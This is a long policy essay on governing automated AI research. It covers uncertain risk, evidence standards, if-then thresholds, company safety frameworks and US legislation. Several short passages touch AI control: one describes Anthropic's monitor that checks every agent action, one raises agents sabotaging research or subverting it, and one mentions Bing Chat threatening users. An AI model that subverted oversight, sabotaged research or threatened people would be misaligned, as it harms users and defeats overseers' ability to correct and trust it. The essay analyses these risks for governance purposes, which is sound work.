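Evidence might settle the question before an explosion happens. Toner and colleagues write that new data "may be insufficient" and that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out, but they do not claim that evidence can never settle it. Some results would be very hard for one side to explain away. If AI did all the research at several companies for two years, with plenty of chips, and progress stayed on its old trend, few people could still expect an explosion soon. If AI chose its own research directions and each doubling of capability took less time than the one before, in messy work as well as coding, it would be much harder to argue that progress will level off.

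Forecasters can also make weaker evidence more useful by stating their predictions in advance. Epoch AI did something similar with past data by fitting several curves to the early part of each trend, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and checking which one best predicted the later part. Two people who chose their curves today would find it harder to adjust them after seeing next year's results.

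The weaker claim, that decisive evidence may come too late, is much more plausible. In the earlier example with returns to research of 1.2, the first three doublings of research effort take 6.0, 5.2 and 4.5 months. If outsiders need to see all three before they can distinguish acceleration from noise, almost 16 months will have passed and software will have become about 12 times as efficient. The next seven doublings take 19 months and multiply efficiency by a further 340 or so, so a government that needed two years to respond would not be ready in time.

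Real evidence has also been slow to reach the public. The public learned only on 5 November that, in METR's view, Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, almost four months earlier. In the same week, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports, the company wrote in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that a later filing said Anthropic had crossed it. METR considered the catastrophic risk from the July models low, so the delay probably did little harm this time. If AI development were faster, four months could include several new generations of models.

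Some of the evidence that Chan and colleagues want would be useful even if the two sides never agreed about an explosion. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Companies could estimate part of it by rechecking old work and counting the errors their reviewers missed, or by recording cases in which AI systems tried to subvert the research. If missed errors rose while AI made more of the important decisions, people would be losing control of the research, whether or not progress was speeding up.

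## How to weigh a risk whose probability is unknown

Decisive evidence about automated AI research may come too late to act on, so a government has to decide with only rough guesses about the danger. Rough guesses can be enough, because the government only needs to judge whether the probability is high enough to justify a particular measure, and some measures require a far higher probability than others.

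### When preparation pays

Suppose automated AI research might end in a disaster that would cost society 100 units, and that preparing for it would cut the loss to 40. (The units and all the numbers are invented.) If preparation costs 1 unit, it pays when the probability of disaster, p, multiplied by the 60 units saved, comes to more than 1:

p > cost of the measure / reduction in the loss = 1 / 60 ≈ 1.7%

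A measure that costs 30 units and brings the same benefit is worth adopting only if p is above 30/60, or 50%. Someone who can only say that p is between 3% and 20% is very unsure about the danger, but knows enough to adopt the first measure and reject the second.

Halting automated research would cost much more than preparation, but it might also prevent more harm. Suppose a halt costs 30 units and removes the loss entirely. The table adds the cost of each action to the remaining loss.

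| Action | Total cost if the research would end in disaster | Total cost if the research would be safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare | 41 | 1 |
| Halt | 30 | 30 |

The halt is better than doing nothing if p is above 30%. But the government could prepare instead, which costs 29 units less than a halt. The halt would save 40 units more than preparing if the harm occurred, so it is the better choice only if p is above 72.5%. An argument that compares a halt only with doing nothing leaves out this cheaper option and so understates how high p must be.

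These results depend on how large the disaster is compared with the cost of preventing it. If the disaster were 1,000 times worse and preparation still left 40% of the loss, a halt would be better than preparation at any p above about 0.07%. Weak evidence could then justify even a halt, at least for someone who expects human extinction and is confident that the halt would work. That confidence is hard to justify, because a halt in one country might move the research to another. If that left the expected loss no lower than preparation does, the halt would not be worth its extra cost at any probability.

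### Expected value and enormous losses

The break-even calculation applies the rule of expected value, which is to multiply the cost of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the action with the lowest total. The rule is difficult to apply here because informed people give very different probabilities. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Extinction by 2100 is a different event from the disaster in the example, but if we use the two figures for p, only the expert would prepare. If preparation cost 0.2 units instead of 1, the break-even point would fall to 0.33% and both would prepare, so people who disagree about the risk can still agree on a measure if it costs little enough.

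In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which discusses the tournament, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use such figures at all. The figures are personal judgements, and past results are a poor guide to a forecaster's accuracy on very rare events. A forecaster who was perfect except that she never gave any event a probability below 1% would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a common scoring method, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a perfect forecaster.

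Another problem, raised in a reader's comment below the essay, is that published forecasts may already account for efforts to prevent the harm. If astronomers were sure that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they could put the chance of an impact near zero, but we would still need to deflect asteroids. The p in the break-even formula has to be the probability of disaster *without* the measure, and few forecasters give that number.

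Expected value also works poorly for very unlikely but enormous losses. If the disaster would mean a loss of 100 billion units and a halt a loss of 30, the halt would beat doing nothing at odds of about one in three billion. No argument is reliable enough to establish that a risk is smaller than that, so anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome could justify almost any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. They add that finite losses can raise the same problem. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would seem to justify drastic measures on very little evidence.

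One reply is that the same arithmetic applies to the drastic measures. A halt might give the lead to a more reckless country, or delay the medicine that would have stopped a pandemic. When there are remote chances of vast harm on both sides, the calculation is little help, and a government does better to rely on the mechanisms with the most evidence behind them. This is a reason to distrust claims about one-in-a-billion events, but it doesn't apply to a risk of around 1%, which is higher than the yearly chance of the fires homeowners insure against.

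### Precaution

Supporters of the precautionary principle would avoid much of this arithmetic. Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, describes it as the idea that regulators should protect people against potential harms even if nobody knows that the harms are likely. The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, so an AI company would have to show that automated research is safe before doing any. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the weak version applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage and does not shift the burden of proof.

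One way to make strong precaution exact is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, the worst outcomes are 100 units for doing nothing, 41 for preparing and 30 for halting, so the rule selects halting. The result would be the same even if p were one in a billion, because the rule doesn't use p.

The standard objection is that precaution can also forbid giving up benefits. The Institute for Progress recommends preparing to "pace" automated research, but it also says that slowing AI down would mean less economic growth, fewer new technologies, and delayed or lost scientific breakthroughs, including cures for diseases. The deaths of patients waiting for a cure are also a serious and irreversible harm. Suppose that counting such losses raises the harm from halting research that would have been safe from 30 units to 50. The worst outcome of a halt is then worse than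 that of preparation, so the rule favours preparing. Its answer depends on which harms the government counts. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls the strong version "literally paralyzing" because every available step, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

The weak version withstands this objection, but mainly because it requires so little. Under it, a government should not use uncertainty as an excuse to ignore a grave threat. That is good advice, but it leaves open how much the government should spend.

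### Regret, robustness and open options

Another rule that needs no probabilities is to keep the largest possible regret small, where regret is the difference between an action's loss and the loss from the best action in the same circumstances. If the research would end in disaster, halting is best, with a loss of 30 units, so a government's regret is 70 if it does nothing and 11 if it prepares. If the research would be safe, doing nothing is best, and the regret is 1 for preparing and 30 for halting. The rule therefore favours preparing, whose largest regret is 11, compared with 30 for halting and 70 for doing nothing.

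This fits the intuition that preparing is a mistake nobody would mind much. However, adding an option that the government would never choose can change which option the rule recommends. Suppose an adviser adds a permanent ban, which she estimates would cost 90 units if the research would have been safe, but only 5 if it would have ended in disaster, because there would have been few benefits to lose. The largest regrets are now 95 for doing nothing, 36 for preparing, 30 for halting and 90 for the ban. The ban is not chosen, but adding it changes the recommendation from preparing to halting, although neither of those options has changed.

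Many policy researchers prefer robust options, meaning those that do acceptably well in every scenario they take seriously. This approach suits the case because the scenarios vary so widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Sarma and colleagues chose their policy proposals for RAND to work across a range of such paths. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise ask for policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the essay's main assumptions prove wrong.

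The weakness of robustness is that it depends equally on what someone decides is acceptable and on which scenarios they consider. A government that will tolerate a total loss of 45 units can choose either preparation or a halt. If its limit is 35 units, only a halt is acceptable, and if its limit is 25, no option is. Narayanan and Kapoor favour promoting competition, including through the open release of models, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Their policy is therefore robust only if the list of scenarios excludes superintelligence. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, which assumes that the change could still come in time, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

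That last difficulty is the reason to keep options open. Suppose p is 10%, and preparation also gives the government the ability to halt the research later. If the research is heading for disaster, a clear warning comes in time in 80% of cases, and the government halts. The average cost is then:

1 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40) = 4.2 units

Doing nothing leads to an average loss of 10 units, and halting immediately leads to a loss of 30. Preparing but never halting leads to a loss of 5, which is 0.8 more than preparing and halting when there is a warning. The option to halt is therefore worth 0.8 units in this example. If the government also halted after false alarms, and these occurred in only 5% of the cases where the research was safe, they would add a loss of 1.35 units, which is more than the option saves. The option is therefore valuable only if the government can tell real warnings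 from false ones, and the existing evidence is poor for that purpose.

The five rules don't all give the same answer, and none is good enough to follow mechanically. But cheap preparation does reasonably well under most of them, whereas a halt is justified only if the probability is high, the potential loss is enormous, or the rule ignores probability altogether.

### How much evidence should policy require?

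Governments also disagree about how much evidence they need before they act. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology.

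The break-even calculation supports requiring strong evidence for expensive measures, since a government shouldn't spend 30 units on a hunch. But it doesn't support applying that standard to every measure, because the less a measure costs, the lower the probability needed to justify it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that a high standard of evidence systematically favours inaction, because the available evidence is biased. Companies can withhold embarrassing facts. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and much of their funding comes from the companies that regulation would affect. Disasters may also give little warning. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that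 record helped engineers to discount warnings about its safety.

Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more evidence, but it can't show that a particular demand is wrong. The same is true of their complaint that five of Bommasani's group had industry ties that were not disclosed in the article.

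Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packaging is process regulation. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since registering models, documenting risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers would produce the missing evidence.

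Without such rules, companies may even have a reason not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down the dangers of their products, because an engineer's worried email can later cause them to lose a lawsuit. A government that waits for companies' documents to show a danger could wait a long time, whether or not the danger exists.

We can use the earlier example to estimate what information is worth. Suppose p is only 1%, too low to justify preparation. Without a test, the government's best choice is to do nothing, at an average cost of 1 unit. If a perfect test could reveal in time whether the research would end in disaster, the government would halt only when necessary, at an average cost of 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 units. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.7 units for the test, even though it shouldn't pay 1 unit to prepare.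 Real tests are far from perfect, so they are worth less. A test is worth nothing if no result could change the government's decision, so a reporting rule should concentrate on indicators for which the two sides predict different results.

Casper and colleagues respond to two objections to requiring documentation. To the objection that it would burden developers, they reply that it costs much less than substantive rules and that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it. This is convincing for registering a model, but less so for an independent risk assessment, which could be very expensive for a small developer. To the objection that the information could lead to stricter regulation later, they reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't avoid learning things. That is right in principle, though a false alarm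 can also persuade policymakers.

Despite their opposing slogans, both camps support policies for gathering evidence. Bommasani's group called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, although Casper and colleagues complain that the group gave regulators no particular role in these measures. Narayanan and Kapoor, among the best-known sceptics of extreme AI risk, support "evidence-seeking policies". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, includes a similar request for reporting by frontier developers. The remaining dispute is mainly about what governments should do before the evidence is available.

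The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. The report doesn't recommend how to resolve the dilemma. The risk of acting too early is easy to underestimate. A useless rule does more damage when it creates an agency, a consulting industry and companies that have adapted to it, because they all then have a reason to keep it. Temporary measures and rules with an expiry date reduce that danger, and measures that gather evidence reduce both the risk of acting too early and the risk of waiting.

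### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restrictions on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a government shouldn't restrict anyone on the basis of a probability it can't explain to the public. This objection is stronger against banning a kind of research than against funding defences against its risks. It isn't decisive on its own, because governments also have a duty to the people who would be harmed if the warnings were correct.

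The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, argues that a measure needs an especially good justification if it restricts activity because of harms that haven't happened yet, if it burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if the government bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these conditions a measure meets, the stronger its justification should be.

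They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and adapt to it. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, people improved browsers and operating systems, issued security updates faster and paid researchers to report flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. Governments could likewise strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, which would help against biological attacks whether or not they involved AI. Because these measures are useful whatever happens to AI, they pass the break-even test even when the probability of an extreme risk is very low.

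The argument for resilience works well for misuse, the subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay. It is much weaker for an irreversible loss of control, because resilience depends on being able to recover. Resilience also takes time to build. They estimate that restricting access to the best models would gain only a few months, since open-weight models are not far behind. But that could matter a great deal to a hospital that needs three months to install its security updates, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience; favouring it over restrictions is reasonable only if somebody pays for it.

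In a comment on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are necessary or that they are unnecessary. He agreed that policies should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also do so if the risk is high. His point is fair, so a resilience programme, like a halt, should be judged by how much of the loss would remain if the pessimists turned out to be right.

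### Five criteria for measures to take now

The Institute for Progress proposes five criteria for near-term measures. It says little about how it derived them, but each makes sense in terms of costs, benefits and options.

The first is to address only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability at which a measure is worth taking. If the disaster caused a loss of 10 units instead of 100, and preparation still prevented 60% of it, the break-even probability would rise from 1.7% to 17%. Irreversibility matters because a government can often wait for reversible harm to appear and then correct its mistake.

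The second is to slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally to speed it up. If their spread slows, people lose benefits even if the research would have been safe. If preparation also delayed useful products worth 5 units, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of the harm were at least 10%. Defenders need AI tools as well, so slowing the spread of those tools could increase the loss the measure is supposed to reduce.

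The third criterion is that a measure should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely. If preparation has side benefits worth 0.9 units, its net cost falls to 0.1 and it becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 0.2%. If the side benefits exceed 1 unit, preparation is worthwhile whatever the probability.

For example, the Institute wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for AI testing, at least $84 million a year. Suppose this would reduce the damage from a $1 trillion disaster by 1%, or $10 billion. The spending would be worthwhile if the chance of such a disaster was above 0.84% a year. If it reduced the damage by only 0.1%, the chance would have to be above 8.4%, so even a small budget can be a bad investment. But the Institute also argues that a stronger CAISI would help with many other AI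 risks even if full automation never happens, which makes the spending much easier to justify.

Fourth, a measure shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. If only careful developers obey a rule, some of the dangerous work moves to careless ones. If this halves the 60 units that a measure saves, the break-even probability doubles to 3.3%. If the move makes a disaster more likely overall, the measure does harm at any probability.

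The last criterion is to avoid creating a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. A 5% chance of misuse that causes a loss of 40 units adds 2 units to the expected loss from preparing and raises the break-even probability to 5%. Such misuse could also cause one of the harms the measure was meant to prevent, and a powerful agency is hard to close.

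The criteria can conflict. The Institute says that all 23 of its proposals meet them, including tighter control of the equipment used to make chips, which is meant to extend the US lead and so gain time to manage the risks. But such controls reduce equipment makers' sales, and if the risks never appear, they would be less useful than a testing centre or better hospital security. Whether they meet the third criterion depends on how much someone values the US lead for its own sake.

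The Institute writes that it is "not arguing" that automation currently justifies implementing its approach to pacing. It asks CAISI to develop guidelines in advance because planning is useful in itself. This is consistent with the break-even calculation, in which planning for a measure can be worthwhile even when the risk's probability is far too low to justify carrying it out.

### What an unprepared government might do

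The Institute also gives a reason to prepare that holds even if the extreme risks aren't real. If AI causes serious disruption, politicians and the public will probably demand action, and a government without a plan may choose a crude measure. The Institute's example is a recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new computing capacity for anything else, including work on safety.

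Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major AI scare, and a 50% chance that an unprepared government would respond to one with a ban that costs 30 units. The expected cost of a ban is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3 units. If preparation costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a ban after a scare, it reduces that expected cost by 1.5 units, so it is worthwhile even if the research is perfectly safe. People who worry more about panic over AI than about AI itself could therefore support preparation too.

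Narayanan and Kapoor start from the opposite position but reach a similar conclusion, warning that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience may have to use extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. Dean Ball, who wants policymakers to keep "the hysterics to a minimum", writes in Hyperdimensional that automated AI research deserves targeted policy action whether it only speeds up ordinary progress or changes the field completely.

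The argument could fail if preparation made a bad reaction more likely. A government that has built the means to slow AI research might use them after a minor scare, when an unprepared government would have found it too difficult to act. In the example, preparation would then add to the expected loss from a ban. The Institute gives no evidence on how prepared and unprepared governments have behaved in similar situations, so its argument is plausible but untested. The risk of overreaction would depend largely on whether the government had decided beforehand what would justify acting.

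## Rules that take effect only if the condition is met

An if-then commitment is a decision of this kind that states in advance which finding will trigger which response. It suits a conditional risk because people can accept it without agreeing on how likely the condition is. Suppose the response is the halt from the earlier example, which means a loss of 30 units. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance that AI research will ever cross the line expects to lose 1.5 units under the rule, compared with 30 from an immediate halt. Someone who thinks research will cross the line next year gets a promise that the halt will follow.

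Every conditional rule needs a trigger, a measurement, someone to judge whether the trigger has been met, and a response. On a road that floods, a gauge shows the water level, and the duty officer closes the road when the water passes a marked height. This works because anyone can read the gauge and the officer loses nothing by closing the road. In AI research, the companies hold the measurements, usually judge the results themselves, and may lose money if they respond.

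### Pacing as the Institute for Progress defines it

The Institute for Progress proposes an if-then version of "pacing". The first step is to specify which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, such as research above a certain speed or aimed at particular capabilities. If a company then crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and chips away from that research. They could be used instead to run existing models for customers, build new applications, or work on safety research and society's defences. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would write guidelines that set the thresholds and explain how companies could make the move while staying commercially viable.

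Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how large such a move could be. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. (Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate.) If a company with the same split moved a quarter of its other research compute to safety, the safety share would rise to 29.5%, almost five times its previous level. Under the earlier formula, with an elasticity of 1 and a weight of one third for labour, capabilities research would slow by about 17%. A company that had been improving its models at twice its old rate would still improve them at about 1.65 times the old rate. To return to the old rate, it would have to take away about 65% of the compute used for capabilities.

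This supports the Institute's claim that paced research could still be much faster than today's. But people who mainly fear the speed itself would need a far larger reallocation than people who want more safety research.

Risky research is also hard to separate from the rest. A method that makes models cheaper to run helps customers, but also lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Better monitoring is safety work, but it may give a company the confidence to hand more research to AI. A company could therefore move many people to approved projects without slowing its self-improvement loop much.

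The proposal is also weaker than a commitment. Crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of a reallocation, and the Institute doesn't ask the government or the companies to commit to any particular guidelines. It thinks most of the value comes from planning together. Leaving the response open is sensible while nobody knows where the thresholds belong, but it gives up the main advantage of an if-then rule, that people don't have to argue about the response again when the warning comes.

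### What happened at Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic already has a threshold of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023. The company would cross it when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), Anthropic planned by then to have taken serious steps to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

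The monitoring has to look for sabotage as well as theft. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI agents doing research have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of such an agent could subtly influence future models without stealing anything.

Anthropic has published figures on its monitoring. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 21,000. Human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week. The system is extensive, but these figures don't show how many harmful actions it missed.

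The policy does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. An earlier version promised that the company would slow or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about the risks. Version 3.0 dropped that promise, according to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of criticisms appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei replied by listing decisions that he said showed the company's commitment to safety, including delaying Mythos.

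In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz finds that the most important remaining promises are regular risk reports, a safety roadmap, and points at which senior people can veto a big advance in capabilities. He calls the document a plan of action because Anthropic can change it at any time.

Anthropic had revised its promises before. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth level of safety measures by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old scheme, and that its policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also records a change to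 the threshold for automated research since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule as it learns more, but outsiders can't rely much on a rule the company can change before it applies.

The August report said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. METR, which also read the private version, judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. METR's formal review said it was plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, she said that from her reading of the report and the policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

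Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since reached the same conclusion, stating in its latest share-sale filing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its present speed and what it expects from its next models. It had not said what it would do about this, only that it was evaluating the implications. The company deserves credit for identifying the crossing, but the public still could not tell whether the planned precautions were in place.

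Part of the difficulty is that the threshold, read strictly, requires AI to cause the whole doubling. By METR's central estimates, Anthropic's total progress was about twice as fast as before, but AI made it only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Someone could therefore accept these estimates and still deny that the company had crossed the threshold in October.

Any rule of this kind also has to specify which years it uses as a baseline. Epoch AI found that the industry's progress became about 90% faster in 2024. If a company kept up with the industry then and has doubled its speed since, it is now progressing almost four times as fast as in 2023. The same pace of research could therefore just meet the threshold or far exceed it, depending on the baseline.

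### How sure must a company be?

METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9x on its main index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. This result wouldn't trigger a rule that applies once the best estimate reaches 2x, but it would trigger one that applies as soon as 2x can't be ruled out. A third version might require confidence that the true figure is above 2x, which would take a best estimate of about 2.5x if the measurements stayed equally noisy. If a rule doesn't say how to treat uncertainty, the company is left to choose among these versions after it has seen the result.

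OpenAI applied a cautious version of this kind of rule to cyberattacks. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for several dangerous capabilities, including cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. It paused activities that involved the model but did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards.

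This is good evidence that a company can act on a trigger before it is certain the trigger has been met. However, the response was a set of safeguards for one model, which is much less of a burden than slowing research across a company. The trigger was also easier to measure, because testers can see whether a model finds unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Acceleration appears only over many months and several models, and someone then has to work out how much of it AI caused.

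Reporting delays make the problem worse. Anthropic's policy provides for risk reports every three to six months. Suppose a company crosses the threshold just after the data for one report end, the next report covers the following six months, and publication takes another month. In those seven months, at double speed, the company has made as much progress as it would have made in 14 months at the old rate. One way to get an earlier warning is to count the models the company expects to have soon, as Anthropic reportedly did in its filing.

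A rule can also use several thresholds. A company might have to bring in outside reviewers at an acceleration of 1.5x, tighten security at 1.75x, and slow down only at a higher figure. A false alarm at the first threshold would do little harm, and the reviewers would already know the company by the time it approached the next one.

### The judge and the rivals

KSL reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions, is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer. Each co-founder has held a stake worth more than $20 billion since the company's shares began trading in November, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). These stakes don't show that any co-founder would misjudge a risk, but investors would not accept a company's accounts on the word of its largest shareholders. A judgement about acceleration leaves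 more room for interpretation than most accounts do.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serves as an internal check and can appoint four of the company's seven directors. The trust may also request an outside review of the risk reports, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. The seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could therefore ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model for safety reasons.

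Even an honest judge might hesitate if rivals kept going. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making clear that the company won't slow down alone. By his account, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever others do, but it also says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

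A company's lead limits what it can do on its own without falling behind. A company four months ahead can pause for two months and still be in front, but one that is level with a rival will fall behind if it pauses at all. A company with no lead can more easily follow a rule that demands better security than one that demands a pause, since most researchers can keep working while others improve the security.

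A shared rule would remove some of this pressure, but each company would want proof that the others were obeying it. The Institute for Progress thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to ensure compliance within the US, without any new technology. But a purely American rule could put US companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. The Institute therefore wants the government and industry to develop ways of verifying how others use their chips, including a fully verifiable data centre. Until such tools work, an international if-then rule would depend heavily on trust and intelligence gathering.

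### What laws and bills require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks that cover models used only internally. Neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research, according to the Institute for Progress, and neither would have forced OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach.

Members of Congress have proposed further measures. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. The table compares these measures, using the Institute's account of the laws and bills.

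| Measure | What it asks of companies | Main limit for automated research |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California law) | Publish a framework covering internal models, and protect some whistleblowers | Companies need not report how much research AI does |
| RAISE Act (New York law) | Publish a framework covering internal models | The same |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026) | Explain how risk assessments affect internal use, report its catastrophic risks to the government, and report critical incidents within 72 hours | The risk reports are confidential |
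| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal bill, June 2026) | Report certain internal models, including some that can speed up AI research | The research provision covers what a model does "when unprompted" |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Accept internal controls and outside auditors | It is voluntary |

A law that requires a company to publish a framework does not necessarily make the framework demanding. Calvin complains that Anthropic supplemented its main policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use of its models.

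The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to a legal trigger for automated research. One of its provisions would apply to an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can substantially speed up or take over advanced AI research. But METR found that Anthropic's research had sped up mainly because AI assisted people, and those people prompt it. If regulators read "unprompted" strictly, a company could double its research speed without having to report it under this provision. Removing the word would close the gap, but the law might then cover almost every good coding model, so Congress would also need to set a numerical threshold.

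Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz describes it as a version of the FRONTIER Act with some tougher provisions and some softer ones. He doubted it was better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law.

The White House accord adds outside scrutiny in principle, but a company that kept its auditors away from automated research would not break any law. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that voluntary frameworks like OpenAI's may eventually have to become mandatory standards, with a role for outside auditors, governments or international bodies (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

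### How much should companies disclose?

McCandlish's worry about helping other developers go faster is a reasonable objection to revealing a training method, but a much weaker one to publishing the overall speed of research. A rival who learns that research is 1.97 times as fast does not learn how to achieve that speed. To decide whether the rules should take effect, the government mainly needs the speed and an independent judgement of how much AI contributed to it.

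The Institute for Progress thinks the danger of disclosure is manageable even for many technical measurements, since most leading companies in the US and China probably know them already. It wants companies to publish far more, including how often people review the work they delegate to AI, how internal models compare with public ones, and how companies divide their compute. It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies may not know about.

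The Institute would keep most of this voluntary, limiting legal mandates for public disclosure to information about risk management, such as safety frameworks and the specifications that tell models how to behave. By contrast, OpenAI wants the law to make companies publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

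OpenAI itself published early figures showing that agents had taken on more work at every stage of research by August 2026 but still rarely did high-level planning. Regular figures of this kind would be useful for a trigger, because a rise in planning by agents would indicate that AI was starting to choose the direction of research. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. Without a duty to report, people outside a company might not know when that changed.

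The case for a legal duty to report is that a company has most reason to stop publishing its figures when they become alarming. Toner and colleagues warn that mandates may discourage informal sharing. At their own workshop, a company employee described how he had used AI to build about a thousand training environments. If lawyers had to approve every such remark, researchers might say less, and the government would get only what companies were required to report. A short list of required figures would discourage sharing less than a broad duty to report anything relevant, particularly if the government kept the most sensitive figures confidential.

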